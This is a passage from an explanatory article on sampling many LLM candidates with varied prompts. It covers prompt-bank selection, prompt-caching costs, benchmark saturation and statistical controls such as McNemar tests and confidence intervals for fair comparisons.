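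A similar calculation can help decide when to stop. If 300 candidates from new variants solve nothing, their success rate is probably below 1 per cent, and the next solution would take more than 100 candidates on average. Candidates for the same question tend to fail together, so 300 failures spread over many questions are better evidence than 300 on a few.

### Choosing prompts from a bank

Picking prompts at random can do worse than using one prompt. Heineman and colleagues took ten prompts from a bank of 100 and generated one candidate from each, then compared the result with ten candidates from a single prompt. Higher is better in every column:

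| Prompts used | Programming (% solved) | Simplification (LENS) | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 41.55 | 61.26 | 87.24 |
| Ten at random | 39.63 | 60.00 | 87.81 |
| Ten most similar | 37.80 | 61.53 | 87.73 |
| Ten most dissimilar | 44.51 | 58.32 | 88.14 |
| Ten best on separate data | – | 62.43 | 87.65 |
| Good prompts from different clusters | – | 66.12 | 87.73 |

Choosing dissimilar prompts worked best for programming and worst for simplification, where some prompts in the bank were bad. For simplification, grouping similar prompts and taking good ones from different groups worked much better. That seems the safest approach when there is data to measure prompt quality. Programming had no such measurement because each problem had its own bank of paraphrases.

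With ten candidates, the programming gain of about 3 points is roughly five problems out of 164. With 100 candidates, the dissimilar prompts scored 49.17 and the single prompt 48.78, a difference of less than one problem. Dissimilar prompts may therefore help most when the budget is small. However, the 3-point gain is also the best result from four selection rules, so some of it could be luck.

A program doesn't have to give every chosen prompt an equal share of the budget. In their main experiments on simplification and translation, Heineman and colleagues counted how often each prompt produced the best output on separate data. They kept the smallest set of prompts that accounted for 60 per cent of these wins, then drew prompts from that set in proportion to their wins.

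### Token costs and caching

Wang and colleagues counted only output tokens, but varied prompts can also make the input more expensive. With *prompt caching*, many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it exactly matches a recent request, because they can reuse their earlier computation. Any change to the prompt loses the discount for everything after it, so varying only the end keeps almost all of the discount.

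Take a request with 8,000 tokens, mostly code files, and 40 candidates of 2,000 tokens each. Assume that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and that a cached input token costs a tenth of the normal price. A strategy instruction has 30 tokens and an idea 150. The model writes all 40 ideas in one call, and the first call fills the cache. With the price of one input token as the unit, the costs are:

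| Change to the instruction | Total cost | Ordinary candidates for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439,200 | 40 |
| Fixed strategies at the end | 440,400 | 40 |
| New ideas at the end | 476,000 | 43 |
| The same ideas at the start | 764,000 | 70 |
| Whole request reworded 40 times | 2,359,200 | 217 |

Ideas placed at the end of the prompt have to beat only 43 ordinary candidates, compared with 70 if they are placed at the start. Rewording the whole request is a poor use of the money here. A program can instead put the unchanged files first and reword only the question after them.

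Caching matters less when the model reasons at length. If each candidate takes 20,000 output tokens, putting the ideas at the start raises the total cost by only 8 per cent over the plain prompt.

Choosing the answer can also take a long time. In Heineman and colleagues' simplification test, generating 100 candidates and choosing one took 184 seconds per sentence, compared with 2 seconds for a single ordinary output. Most of that time went to comparing every pair of candidates. A varied pool and an ordinary one of the same size both need these comparisons, which leave less of the budget for generating candidates.

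### Do strong models gain less?

In Wang and colleagues' HumanEval tests, self-written ideas helped the smaller Qwen2.5 models but not the largest. These are the numbers of problems, out of 164, that each model left unsolved:

| Model | Plain prompt | Own ideas | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Ideas from four models eliminated at least half of the failures at all three model sizes, so even the largest model still had room to improve. Its own ideas fixed none of its six failures, but this is weak evidence that strong models gain less, because a set of ideas that fixes 30 per cent of such failures on average would still fix none of six about 12 per cent of the time. I think the HumanEval result is mostly due to the benchmark having become too easy.

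*Beyond Accuracy* has the same problem with stronger models. All four solved more than 95 per cent of its 80 mathematics problems with the "single" prompt, so none had more than three failures to correct. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found this kind of saturation widespread across 60 benchmarks, though less severe on larger test sets.

A benchmark can also be too hard to show a gain. After Gurung and colleagues trained their small model on varied solutions, its pass@64 rose from 20.0 to 28.0 per cent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench. The score barely changed on the easy problems, where the original model already solved 97.7 per cent, or on the hard problems of another benchmark, where the original model solved 2.0 per cent.

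Harder tests give mixed results. Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026), in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that can require web browsing, files and code. Their system, based on Qwen-Plus, made three attempts per task, either with one shared instruction or with three different strategies, and a model judged the results:

| GAIA level | Shared instruction | Tokens | Different strategies | Tokens |
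|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 56.7% | 70,900 | 51.9% | 82,100 |
| 2 | 23.1% | 80,900 | 38.7% | 81,800 |
| 3 (hardest) | 10.8% | 84,000 | 11.5% | 130,900 |

Different strategies did much better on level 2 for almost the same number of tokens. On level 3, they used 56 per cent more tokens for a gain of 0.7 points. The level 3 percentages are all consistent with a total of 130 runs, in which case the gain amounts to a single run.

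Claude Sonnet 4's gain on APPS and the Gemini 3 Flash results on ARC-AGI-2 also suggest that capable models can benefit when they still fail often. Romanou and colleagues found that frontier models were sensitive to prompt wording in much the same way as smaller open models, so different prompts may still produce different failures. But *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that adding worked examples made GPT-6 worse at mathematics, and suggests that redundant examples interfere with reasoning the model already does well. Users of the strongest current models will learn more from a trial on their own difficult questions than from these averages.

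### Controls for a fair trial

A varied pool can beat an ordinary one for reasons that have nothing to do with variety. These controls rule out the main ones:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Equal total tokens, including those spent on writing variants | The varied pool won because it used more computation |
| Fresh ordinary candidates for the same questions | The pilot failures were bad luck |
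| A tuned temperature, if the model accepts one | The ordinary candidates were too alike because of a poor setting |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Any disturbance, or a longer prompt, would have helped |
| The best single variant, chosen on other questions | One variant was better and the others added nothing |
| Variants written by the answering model | A stronger model supplied the solution |
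| A record of the model version for every call | The provider changed the model during the trial |
| Confidence intervals over questions | The result depended on which questions were in the test |

**Budget.** The number of candidates is a fair measure of the budget only if each one takes about the same amount of compute, as *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (2024) points out. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026), which studies route-finding and similar problems, argues that researchers must choose one unit of budget before comparing ways to divide it. For hosted models, money is probably the best unit because it accounts for caching.

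The best temperature may be higher than the default, but raising it too far reduces the number of problems solved. In Gurung and colleagues' tests, four ordinary candidates solved 42 of the hard problems at temperature 0.85, 64 at 1.5 and 34 at 2.5.

**Irrelevant text.** Wang and colleagues used nonsense verse as a control, but each piece was only a line or two long, while the ideas for programming problems had to be at least five sentences. A better control for those ideas would add five sentences about an unrelated topic.

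The 2024 study of sample allocation compares its mixtures with the single configuration that does best on training questions and with an even mixture of all configurations. The first comparison shows whether mixing helps, and the second shows whether tuning each configuration's share improves on an even split. When Heineman and colleagues replaced their randomly chosen single prompt with the one that had done best on separate data, the advantage of using many prompts shrank for translation. For simplification, the single prompt did better than many prompts when the pool was small.

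Heineman and colleagues' programming test lacked this control. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the paraphrases for weaker models such as CodeLlama, and its instructions allowed it to "be creative in proposing potential solutions". Some of the gain may therefore have come from GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of programming. A user who only wants better answers can accept this help, but should then compare the results with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers.

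During the trials in *Compile as Hypothesis*, accuracy dropped for a while because a provider had changed the model it was serving. Another service sold qwen3.8-flash as an independent frontier model. The researchers began checking the model's name on every call and stopping the run if it changed. Alternating ordinary and varied requests would also help, since an unnoticed change would then affect both pools.

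**Confidence intervals.** Both pools should answer the same questions, so that the analysis can focus on the questions where they differ. If only the varied pool solves $b$ of $n$ questions and only the ordinary pool solves $c$, the estimated gain and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\Big)}$$

Suppose only the varied pool solves 5 per cent of the questions and only the ordinary pool solves another 2 per cent. The gain is 3 percentage points. With 164 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the trial can't establish a gain. With 600 questions, it runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 points.

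When the pools differ on only a few questions, the exact McNemar test used in *Beyond Accuracy* is more reliable. It gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven, which is 29 per cent if the varied pool wins six questions and loses two.

Repeating the trial with new random samples doesn't fix this, because the test problems stay the same. Heineman and colleagues marked the gain from dissimilar prompts with 100 candidates as statistically significant, although it was less than one problem out of 164. Their significance test presumably didn't account for how much the result could change with a different set of problems.
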